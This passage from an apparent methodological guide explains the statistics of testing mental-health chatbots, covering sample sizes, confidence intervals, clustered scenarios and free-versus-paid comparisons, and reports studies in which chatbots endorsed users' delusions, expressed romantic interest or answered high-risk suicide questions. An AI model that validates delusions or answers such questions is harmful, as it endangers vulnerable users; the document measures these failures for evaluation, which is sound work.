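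The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses. Suppose clinicians check the judge on 100 acceptable conversations and it wrongly flags five. The estimated specificity is 95%, but a 95% confidence interval, the usual range for chance error, runs from about 89% to 98%. At 98%, an observed rate of 5.85% corresponds to a true rate of about 4%. At 89%, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for every conversation the judge flagged. The true rate is therefore probably somewhere between zero and 4%. With 2,000 acceptable conversations and 100 false alarms, the range would still be zero to about 2%.

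Sensitivity, the share of failures the judge catches, is hard to estimate because failures are rare. If 1% of conversations are failures, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, too few to show how many the judge misses. In a set of 10,000 conversations with 100 failures, the judge might flag 585 conversations and catch 90 of the failures. Clinicians could read all 585 to remove the false alarms, but the ten missed failures would still be among the other 9,415, and reading 500 of those at random would most likely turn up one or none. Adding conversations with known failures gives a better estimate, provided they are about as hard to recognise as the failures in the actual test, because easier ones would make the estimate too high.

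Both figures can also vary from chatbot to chatbot, as GPT-4o's uneven agreement with the clinicians suggests. If Alder and Birch both fail in 1% of conversations, but the judge's specificity is 97% for Alder and 93% for Birch, it will flag 3.9% of Alder's conversations and 7.8% of Birch's. Using one correction for both would leave most of this false difference in place. Clinicians therefore need to check a sample from each chatbot, and the comparison has to include the uncertainty from both samples.

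## How many conversations are needed

A tester needs 299 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations. Measuring a failure rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes about 460. Distinguishing a chatbot that fails in 10% of conversations from one that fails in 5% takes about 430 conversations with each. These figures assume that the conversations are independent and that each has its own scenario. A test that runs a few scenarios many times may need several times as many conversations.

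### Seeing at least one failure

If Alder fails in a share p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same reasoning as for the turns of a single conversation. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ can be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| True failure rate | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
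| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs 100 will see one failure on average, but has only a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

These numbers apply separately to each group the tester wants to make a claim about. If 299 conversations are split equally among six groups of users, each group gets about 50, and a failure has to occur in nearly 6% of a group's conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

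The formula applies only to conversations drawn according to a plan, not to a search for weaknesses.

### What a test without failures rules out

The same equation shows how high the failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tester who has seen 20 good conversations and no bad ones can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that Alder fails in 13.9% of conversations, or about one in seven. If it failed that often, 20 in a row would still go well 5% of the time.

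For larger tests, a shortcut called the *rule of three* puts p at about 3/n. It works because the equation is equivalent to n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians usually trace the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients. With 300 good conversations, the rule gives an upper limit of 1%, and the exact answer is 0.99%. With 20, it gives 15%, which is slightly too high.

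Testing is impractical for very rare failures. By the same rule, a tester would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10 million.

Some software gives an upper limit of 16.8% for 20 good conversations because it calculates a two-sided interval. This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the formula uses 0.025 instead of 0.05. Either figure is acceptable, but the tester should state which one they used.

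An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual failure rate. A company that applied the 13.9% to a million conversations would plan for 139,000 failures after a test that found none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious figure in later calculations can backfire, and recommends using *Bayesian* analysis to combine the test result with what is already known. This method starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the data.

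If the prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 20 conversations without a failure give an average estimate of 4.5% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 13.3%. With a prior that has about the weight of one failure in 100 earlier conversations, the average estimate is 0.8% and the 95% limit is 2.5%. Almost all of this precision comes from the earlier conversations, which may have been with a different version of the chatbot. A company could also choose a prior that makes its chatbot look safer, so it should publish the raw counts as well.

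### Intervals around a measured rate

When there are some failures, a *confidence interval* gives a range for the true rate. The method for calculating a 95% interval should produce a range that contains the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The usual formula for an observed rate p̂ is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The formula relies on the *central limit theorem*, according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The approximation is poor when there are few conversations or few failures. If there are no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the chatbot never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) pointed out this problem in medical research, where serious side effects are also rare.

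In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the error with simulated test results. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The simulated scores ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and these intervals are much less reliable when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, about 37% of tests with 100 conversations find no failures and produce an interval from 0% to 0%, so at most 63% of the intervals can contain the true rate.

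The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval doesn't use the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the failure rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as in the test. Its upper limit is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is usually wider than necessary.

The *Wilson* interval keeps the normal approximation but corrects its main weakness. The usual formula calculates the likely error from the observed rate, which is why the error vanishes when there are no failures. Wilson's method calculates it from each possible true rate p instead, and keeps every p that satisfies:

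|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation. With z = 1.96, its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Failures | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 of 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 15 of 300 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

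Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual formula for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for those. The Wilson interval is no harder to calculate and also works for small tests, so there is little reason to use anything else for a simple failure rate.

The usual formula is still good enough for planning. To estimate a rate p with a margin of error d, the tester needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d² conversations. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, the tester needs 456. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number to about 1,825.

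When failures are rare, the precision of the estimated failure rate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. With k failures, the margin of error is about 2/√k of the estimated rate, so an estimate based on 16 failures could be off by half, and one based on 100 could be off by a fifth. If a chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations, a tester needs about 100,000 conversations to see 100 failures.

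### Telling two chatbots apart

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. The tester may report a difference when the chatbots are equally safe, or miss a real one. By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of the first error and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is called the test's *power*. The number of conversations needed with each chatbot is then about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

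The 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For failure rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 430. This is a simple case of Miller's formula for two chatbots tested on separate sets of scenarios. Testing both on the same scenarios often reduces the number needed.

| Failure rates | Conversations with each chatbot |
|---|---|
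| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |

The last two rows show that small differences take many conversations to detect, whether failures are rare or common. With only 100 conversations per chatbot, the chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 5% is about 27%. The most likely result is "no significant difference", even though one chatbot fails twice as often.

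In Miller's example of a general test, two models answer the same questions, and detecting a difference of three percentage points between them takes 969 questions. Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Mental health tests rarely have that many scenarios. SAFE-Teen has 106 and SIM-VAIL has 30 user profiles, so testers may be tempted to run each scenario many times to get a larger sample.

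### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Repeated runs produce *clustered data*, observations that resemble each other because they share a user, scenario or conversation. In an extreme case, Alder might always fail in 1% of possible scenarios and never fail in the rest. A tester who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 conversations, just over the 299 independent conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. But there is only a 26% chance that the 30 scenarios include one where Alder fails, and repeating the others can't reveal a failure.

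Runs of the same scenario are usually similar but not identical. Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intraclass correlation*, r. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. For example, if a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations overall and r is 0.75, a chatbot that has failed a scenario once will fail it again in about 76% of further runs. If r were 0, it would fail again in only 5%.

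The correlation determines how much information the repeated runs add. Let σ² be the variance of a single result, which is p(1 − p) for a simple pass or failure. A share r of this variance comes from differences between scenarios, and the rest from differences between runs of the same scenario. If the tester runs S scenarios m times each, the first part averages out over S scenarios and the second over all Sm conversations:

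variance of the failure rate = rσ²/S + (1 − r)σ²/(Sm)

With n = Sm conversations, this equals σ²/n × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The expression in square brackets is called the *design effect*. Dividing by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent conversations that would estimate the rate equally well:

effective size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues found an intraclass correlation (r) of 0.75 across three runs of each profile and chatbot. At that value, 30 scenarios count as 30 independent conversations if each is run once and 36 if each is run three times. Running each 100 times produces 3,000 conversations, but they count as only about 40. The effective size can't exceed S/r, which is 40 here, however many times each scenario is run.

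The 0.75 is only an illustration, because the correlation that matters for one chatbot's failure rate could be higher or lower. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated their correlation from scores of 1 to 10 rather than pass/fail results. They also combined scores from nine chatbots, so part of the correlation arises because some chatbots consistently score worse than others.

The average of three runs has a reported correlation of 0.9. This means that another three runs of the same 30 profiles would give similar scores, but it doesn't show that 30 different profiles would.

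### How much the correlation varies

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the formula against real test results, though not for mental health. One test used school mathematics problems made from templates, so several problems could be variants of the same one. The correlation between variants was 0.74, close to SIM-VAIL's figure. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time.

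The simple formula predicts that concentrating the problems on ten templates will multiply the standard deviation by 2.8, the square root of the design effect. The measured factor was about 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the tests with 100 templates used a large share of the templates available, which made their scores unusually stable. With an adjustment for this, Qiu's prediction was almost exactly right.

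Qiu also examined programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation within a project was only about 0.04. Choosing 40 tasks from two projects was about as good as choosing 26 at random. The correlation also varied between the AI systems attempting the tasks, so a value from one test or chatbot may be wrong for another.

SAFE-Teen's 983 variants of 106 scenarios resemble the mathematics problems. If variants of the same scenario also had a correlation of about 0.75, the 983 variants would carry as much information as roughly 136 independent scenarios. The correlation may be lower in Mock and colleagues' test, because its variants change how the teenager behaves and not just superficial details.

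The VERA-MH study has clustering at several levels. Each chatbot had 30 conversations, which used only ten user profiles. If the correlation between conversations with the same profile were 0.75, those 30 would count as only 12 independent conversations when estimating the chatbot's failure rate. The real number may be higher, since three different models played each profile. Bentley and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their agreement figures by repeatedly resampling whole conversations. This accounts for correlation among the five ratings in each conversation, but treats conversations with the same profile as independent. They warn that results for a single chatbot need caution because each has only 30 conversations.

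### Calculating an interval from clustered data

The simplest safe method is to average the runs of each scenario and treat each average as one observation. A tester with 30 scenarios then has 30 observations, however many times each scenario ran. Miller recommends this for repeated answers to the same question. For different but related questions, such as several about one text, Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which use the observed similarity within each group to adjust the margin of error. On one reading test, the adjusted margin was three times as wide as the unadjusted one.

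With few scenarios, even these methods can give intervals that are too narrow. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, clustered standard errors also failed in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable. Qiu drew whole templates at random from the test data. With ten templates, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten templates don't show enough of the variation between templates.

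Qiu got better results by estimating r from other data and multiplying the usual margin by the square root of the design effect. For single attempts at the concentrated tests, the wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time. A chatbot tester could estimate r from an earlier test of a similar model. For rare failures, it would be sensible to use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula instead, because the usual margin is zero when no failures are observed, and multiplying it would not widen the interval.

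Testers should not lower the temperature to remove the variation between runs. At a temperature of zero, a model that normally answers an ambiguous message directly in 43 of 100 runs would probably do so in nearly all runs or almost none. The results would look more consistent but would no longer describe the chatbot people use. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can also make the overall score less precise. In one example, setting it to zero triples the variance between questions because each question's score becomes either 0 or 1.

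### When many runs are the right choice

Running a few scenarios many times is the right design when the tester wants to know about those particular scenarios. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) describes a study that used this design, published in August 2025 by Ryan McBain of RAND, an American research organisation, and colleagues. Thirteen clinical experts sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers then sent each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 replies.

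In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025), a researcher described a high-risk question that ChatGPT answered all 100 times it was asked. By the rule of three, the true answer rate was probably at least 97%. A single run could not have distinguished this question from one that ChatGPT answers half the time.

Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reports that chatbots were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk. Running each question 100 times lets the researchers tell whether a chatbot treats similar questions differently or gives different answers to the same question.

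Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time and Claude 69%. Each percentage covers a whole risk level and is based on hundreds of replies, but to only four questions, so replacing one question could change it considerably.

The same problem affects the most reassuring result, that all three chatbots consistently declined the six very-high-risk questions. For each question, 100 refusals put an upper limit of about 3% on how often that version of the chatbot would answer it. But six questions are little evidence about others like them. Even if they were a random sample of all such questions, the chatbot might still answer up to 39% of the rest, by the same formula that gives 13.9% for 20 conversations.

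Stamatis and colleagues put the same 30 questions, six of them very high risk, to newer models. GPT-5.1 answered the very-high-risk questions directly in 82 of 600 replies (13.67%). One question accounted for 81 of those direct answers, and the other five together got one in 500 runs. If all 600 replies were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 16.4%. But these results imply a correlation of about 0.8 between replies to the same question, so the 600 replies carry about as much information about new questions as seven or eight independent ones.

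Stamatis and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 differed from their own model, Ash, on six very-high-risk questions, and that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time. The whole difference comes from one question, which GPT-5.1 answered 81 times and Ash never answered. The result is convincing for these six questions but is weak evidence about very-high-risk questions in general.

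Running the same transcript many times is also useful after a developer has fixed a known failure. If a chatbot used to give a dangerous reply at the end of a transcript, 299 good replies in a row would show that the failure rate on that transcript is now probably below 1%. They wouldn't show whether the fix works when the user phrases things differently.

Cost is another reason to repeat scenarios. If writing and checking a scenario costs C and running it once costs c, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is:

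m = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r]

A VERA-MH conversation costs just over $1. If a clinician's work on a new scenario costs $100 and r is 0.75, the best number of runs per scenario is about six. With a budget of $3,000, this gives an effective size of 36, only slightly more than the 30 from running each scenario once. If r were only 0.1, the best number would be 30 runs per scenario, which would raise the effective size from 30 to about 178. Repetition is most useful when scenarios are expensive and their results vary a lot from run to run.

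### Dividing a budget of 300 conversations

If enough scenarios already exist, new scenarios are always at least as useful as repeated ones for estimating an overall rate. The table compares three ways of using 300 conversations per chatbot, with r at 0.75. The last column assumes that the first chatbot fails in 5% of conversations and that each chatbot gets its own scenarios. It gives the failure rate a second chatbot would need for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

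| Design | Effective size | Margin around a 5% rate | Detectable rate for a second chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 300 | ±2.5 points | 11% |
| 100 scenarios, three times each | 120 | ±3.9 points | 16% |
| 60 scenarios, five times each | 75 | ±4.9 points | 20% |

With the last design, the second chatbot would have to fail about four times as often as the first for the test to reliably detect the difference. If r were 0.2, the three designs would have effective sample sizes of 300, 214 and 167, so the choice of design would matter less.

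If a tester runs every scenario only once, the developer can't tell whether a failed scenario always fails or failed by chance. The tester could therefore run 250 scenarios once and save 50 conversations for rerunning the ones that fail. At a failure rate of 5%, about 12 scenarios would fail, so each could be rerun four times.

The failure rate should come only from the first 250 conversations, because the reruns all use scenarios chosen for having failed. But the reruns also provide an estimate of r. If p is the overall failure rate and q is the share of reruns that fail again:

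r = (q − p)/(1 − p)

If 60% of the reruns fail, r is about 0.58, and the tester can use this value to plan the next test. The estimate is rough because it is based on only about 12 failed scenarios, but it comes from the chatbot and the kind of conversation being tested.

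## Comparing free, paid, small and large models

A *tier* is a version of a chatbot that differs from others in price, account type, model size or reasoning effort. People compare tiers to find out whether paid, larger or newer versions are safer. These comparisons need as many conversations as any other, and they're often harder to interpret because tiers usually differ in several ways at once.

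### What can differ between tiers

| Meaning of "tier" | Example | What may change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Free ChatGPT and a paid plan | Model, memory, context window |
| Model size | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | Training, sometimes the model's design |
| Reasoning effort | One model set to low or high effort | Speed, length of the reply |
| Release date | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Size, training, standing instructions |
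| Account type | No account and a personal account | Memory, safety settings |
| App or API | ChatGPT and the model behind it | System prompt, classifiers, choice of model |

*Reasoning effort* is how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users may see only the answer.

A subscription can change the model's memory and context window as well as which model answers. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free accounts have a smaller context window and more limited memory than paid ones, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* advertises longer memory and a larger context window for its $8-a-month plan. If free ChatGPT fails to respond to a suicidal remark from 100 turns earlier and the paid version doesn't, the remark may have fallen outside the free version's context window. More expensive options can also have less memory. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*,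 memory didn't work with GPT-5.5 Pro, which only the more expensive plans included.

A user's plan doesn't identify the model they get. Free and paid users both had access to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the free model and says that free users can ask it to think longer and that the default can change. Two people on the same plan may also get different models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Terra in October 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) said that some Plus and Pro users might see Terra at medium effort in a default setting where others saw GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

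The model can also change in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying later that month that this *routing* happens separately for each message and that the switch is temporary. A tester who selects GPT-4o in the app and describes a crisis may therefore attribute replies from two or three models to GPT-4o.

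### What to hold constant and what to record

A psychiatrist whose patients use free ChatGPT wants to know how the whole product behaves, so the tester should leave its memory, instructions and routing as a customer would find them. A developer who wants to know whether a larger model is safer should instead run the larger and smaller models through the API with the same system prompt, effort setting and conversation history, so that size is as nearly as possible the only difference.

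The tester should record the date of every run, the plan and account type, the effort setting, the memory settings and any custom instructions. Through the API, the tester can usually record the exact, dated model version. The app may show only a label such as "GPT-5 Auto". Turley wrote that users can find out which model is active by asking ChatGPT, but asking during a test changes the conversation, and the answer may not apply to earlier messages.

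Testers should also test different tiers at the same time. If a tester runs the free version in the last week of September and the paid version in the first week of October, an update between them will look like a benefit of paying. Testing both tiers in random order within the same few hours avoids this problem. It also makes an update easier to spot, because the results for both tiers may shift together.

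### Running the same scenarios on both tiers

If both tiers get the same scenarios, the tester can do a *paired analysis*, which compares the tiers on each scenario so that differences in difficulty between scenarios don't affect the result.

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios once on Alder's free version and once on its paid version:

| | Paid version passes | Paid version fails |
|---|---|---|
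| **Free version passes** | 62 | 4 |
| **Free version fails** | 14 | 20 |

The free version fails in 34 scenarios and the paid version in 24. Both versions get the same result in 82 scenarios, so those scenarios don't show which is safer. In the other 18, the free version alone fails in 14 and the paid version alone fails in four. If the versions were equally safe, each of these 18 results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur in about 3% of tests. This calculation is *McNemar's test*.

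The size of the difference matters more than whether it passes the test. With b scenarios that only the free version fails, c that only the paid version fails, and n scenarios in total, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is approximately:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The difference is 10 percentage points, with an interval from 1.9 to 18.1. If the same failure rates had come from two separate sets of 100 scenarios, the interval would have run from −2.5 to 22.5, and the tester couldn't have ruled out that the versions were equally safe. Without pairing, the tester would need about 240 scenarios per version to match the precision of 100 paired scenarios.

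A tester who runs each scenario several times on both versions can subtract the paid version's failure rate from the free version's in each scenario and treat each difference as one observation. When a simulated user reacts to the replies, the two conversations diverge after the first turn. Pairing them is still worthwhile because they share a user, a situation and a request, though it may reduce the uncertainty less.

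### A test of free and paid ChatGPT

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, is the best-known comparison of free and paid versions. Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026) wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send, based on five groups of symptoms from a clinical interview for psychosis risk: delusions, suspiciousness, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication. They paired each message with a control of similar length and structure but without psychotic content. The Washington Times (2026) describes one pair, in which a woman suspects that a clone has replaced her husband or, in the control, that he is having an affair.

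On 28 and 29 August 2025, the researchers sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT in the web app. GPT-5 Auto was the default for paying users, GPT-4o was the previous paid default, and "Free" was the version available without a subscription or an account. Each version answered each message once, in a separate session, for 474 replies in all.

Two clinicians rated every reply as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2), without knowing which version had written it. According to the description of the study's public dataset (2025), the researchers averaged the two ratings and rounded down. A reply rated 0 by one clinician and 1 by the other counted as completely appropriate, so the combined scores lean in ChatGPT's favour. The clinicians rated each message and reply together, so they could presumably tell which messages were psychotic.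 Their expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the comparison between versions than the comparison between psychotic and control messages.

The researchers reported *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, in this case the odds of a worse rating after a psychotic message by the odds after a control message. The researchers used *proportional odds regression*, which assumes that psychotic content multiplies the odds by the same factor whether "worse" means a rating of at least 1 or a rating of 2.

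Shen and colleagues analysed the data in two ways, once with all three versions in one model and once with a separate model for each. The table gives the odds ratios from the preprint, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Versions analysed together | Versions analysed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.84 (12.45 to 53.66) | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | not given | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
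| GPT-5 Auto | 8.53 (3.05 to 23.84) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

The published odds ratios match those in the preprint. NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a summary of the published article, gives 25.84 with the same interval, about 8.5 for GPT-5 Auto, and the same three figures from the separate analyses. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports 43-fold odds for the free version because it uses the separate analyses. Quotations from the published article refer to "less appropriate" responses instead of the preprint's "inappropriate" ones, which is more accurate because a rating of "somewhat appropriate" also counts towards the odds ratio.

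### Where "26 times" comes from

The figure of 25.84 compares psychotic messages with control messages within the free version of ChatGPT, not free ChatGPT with paid ChatGPT. A reader could easily miss this from the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, although the article explains the comparison correctly further down. The Washington Times gives the 26 as a figure for ChatGPT overall, but it applies only to the free version.

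The figure is also a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If more than 4% of the control messages got a worse rating, "26 times more likely" would mean that more than 100% of the psychotic messages did. Suppose 5% of the control messages got a rating of 1 or 2. Their odds would be 0.053, and multiplying by 25.84 gives odds of 1.36, or a probability of 58%, for the psychotic messages. Worse ratings would then be about 12 times as likely after a psychotic message, which is still a very large effect but less than half the headline figure.

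In the joint analysis, the odds ratio for the paid version, GPT-5 Auto, was 0.33 times the free version's (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.68). Psychotic content therefore raised the odds of a worse rating about three times as much in the free version as in GPT-5 Auto, though the true factor could plausibly be from 1.5 to 6.

This ratio can mislead because it also depends on how each version handles ordinary messages. Suppose Alder's free version fails on 2% of control messages and 40% of psychotic ones, and its paid version fails on 10% and 50%. The odds ratio is about 33 for the free version and 9 for the paid one, so the paid version looks much safer even though it fails more often on both kinds of message. According to NEI's summary, ChatGPT's replies to control messages were mostly rated completely appropriate, so differences on those messages probably don't explain the whole result.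 Directly comparing the replies to psychotic messages would settle the question. The public dataset identifies which message each version was answering, so anyone can make this comparison or run a paired analysis.

The study can't show why GPT-5 Auto did better. Unlike GPT-5 Auto, the other version was free and required no account, and it may also have differed in its model, instructions and choice of reasoning effort. The reason may not matter much to a psychiatrist. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, notes in Dolan's article that OpenAI has reported 900 million users but only 50 million subscribers, so most people would get the free version, which did worst. JAMA Network (2026) says in its news release that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely than others to have little money.

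The results are from two days in August 2025. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI estimates greatly reduced undesired replies in mental health conversations. The free model has also changed since then. Some newer evidence agrees with the August results. *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist* (Craig, 2026) reports that the same team has tested free and paid versions of both ChatGPT and Gemini, and that the free versions failed most often. The article doesn't give separate failure rates, so it's unclear how large the gap is now.

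### When only one tier has a significant result

Jutla told Dolan that the researchers saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and that, statistically, both generated inappropriate responses at "the same greatly elevated rate". The data don't support the claim that the rates are the same, because failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none, especially when the estimates are this uncertain.

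The published intervals allow a rough comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto. On a logarithmic scale, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives a standard error of 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for GPT-5 Auto. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.46² + 0.41²), or about 0.62. GPT-4o's odds ratio is 1.6 times GPT-5 Auto's, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 5, so GPT-5 Auto could be considerably better than GPT-4o or somewhat worse. The researchers sent both versions the same messages, so a paired analysis might narrow this range.

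The same calculation shows why overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference. In the separate analyses, the free version's interval starts at 18.44 and GPT-5 Auto's ends at 21.02, an overlap that JAMA Network mentions in its release. But the free version's odds ratio is 4.8 times GPT-5 Auto's, with an interval of about 1.4 to 16, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Testers can make the opposite mistake when one tier has a statistically significant result and another doesn't. Suppose a tester wants to know whether Alder fails more often in long conversations, and runs 200 short and 200 long ones on each tier:

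| Tier | Failures in short conversations | Failures in long conversations | Increase, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 20 (10%) | 36 (18%) | 8 points (1 to 15) |
| Paid | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) | 5 points (−1 to 11) |

The increase is significant for the free version but not for the paid one, yet the tester has no good evidence that length affects the versions differently. The increases differ by 3 points, and the interval for that difference runs from −6 to 12. Six fewer failures in the free version's long conversations would have made the two rows identical.

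A claim that tiers differ therefore needs its own estimate and interval. Shen and colleagues correctly compared the free version with GPT-5 Auto by estimating the 0.33 directly.

### Size, release date and reasoning effort

*DelusionEval*, which replays excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who experienced delusions, is better suited to comparing models than products. Moore and colleagues sent the same excerpts to every model through an API, without app instructions or memory. The table shows how often the models' replies endorsed a delusion, expressed romantic interest in the user or discouraged self-harm. Each column covers only the excerpts chosen for that behaviour. Lower figures are better in the first two columns, and higher figures in the last:

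| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 35.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 47.7% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4.0% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2% | 14.3% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 10.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
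| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47.7% | 53.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 51.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4% | 28.1% | 14.0% |

*Larger models* weren't consistently safer. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model, Mini, did best on several behaviours. Across the four delusional behaviours that Moore and colleagues measured, Mini's rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than the full model's (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3) and 6.8 points lower than Nano's (3.0 to 10.6). Haiku, the smallest Claude model, expressed romantic interest about a third as often as Opus, the largest, and discouraged self-harm slightly more often. These Claude models come from different releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

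Looking at only one column can be misleading. The small Qwen model endorsed delusions about half as often as the large one, but it almost never discouraged self-harm. A model that engages very little with what the user writes could produce both results. The two Qwen models also differ in design, which could explain part of the gap between them.

*Newer models* weren't consistently safer either. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and the rate fell sharply only with GPT-5.4. At Google, the rate fell from 59.8% to 32.1% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 47.7% to 61.9% between the smaller Flash-Lite versions. Testing only one model size would therefore have given a misleading picture of the new generation. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing progress between companies, because the models came out at different times.

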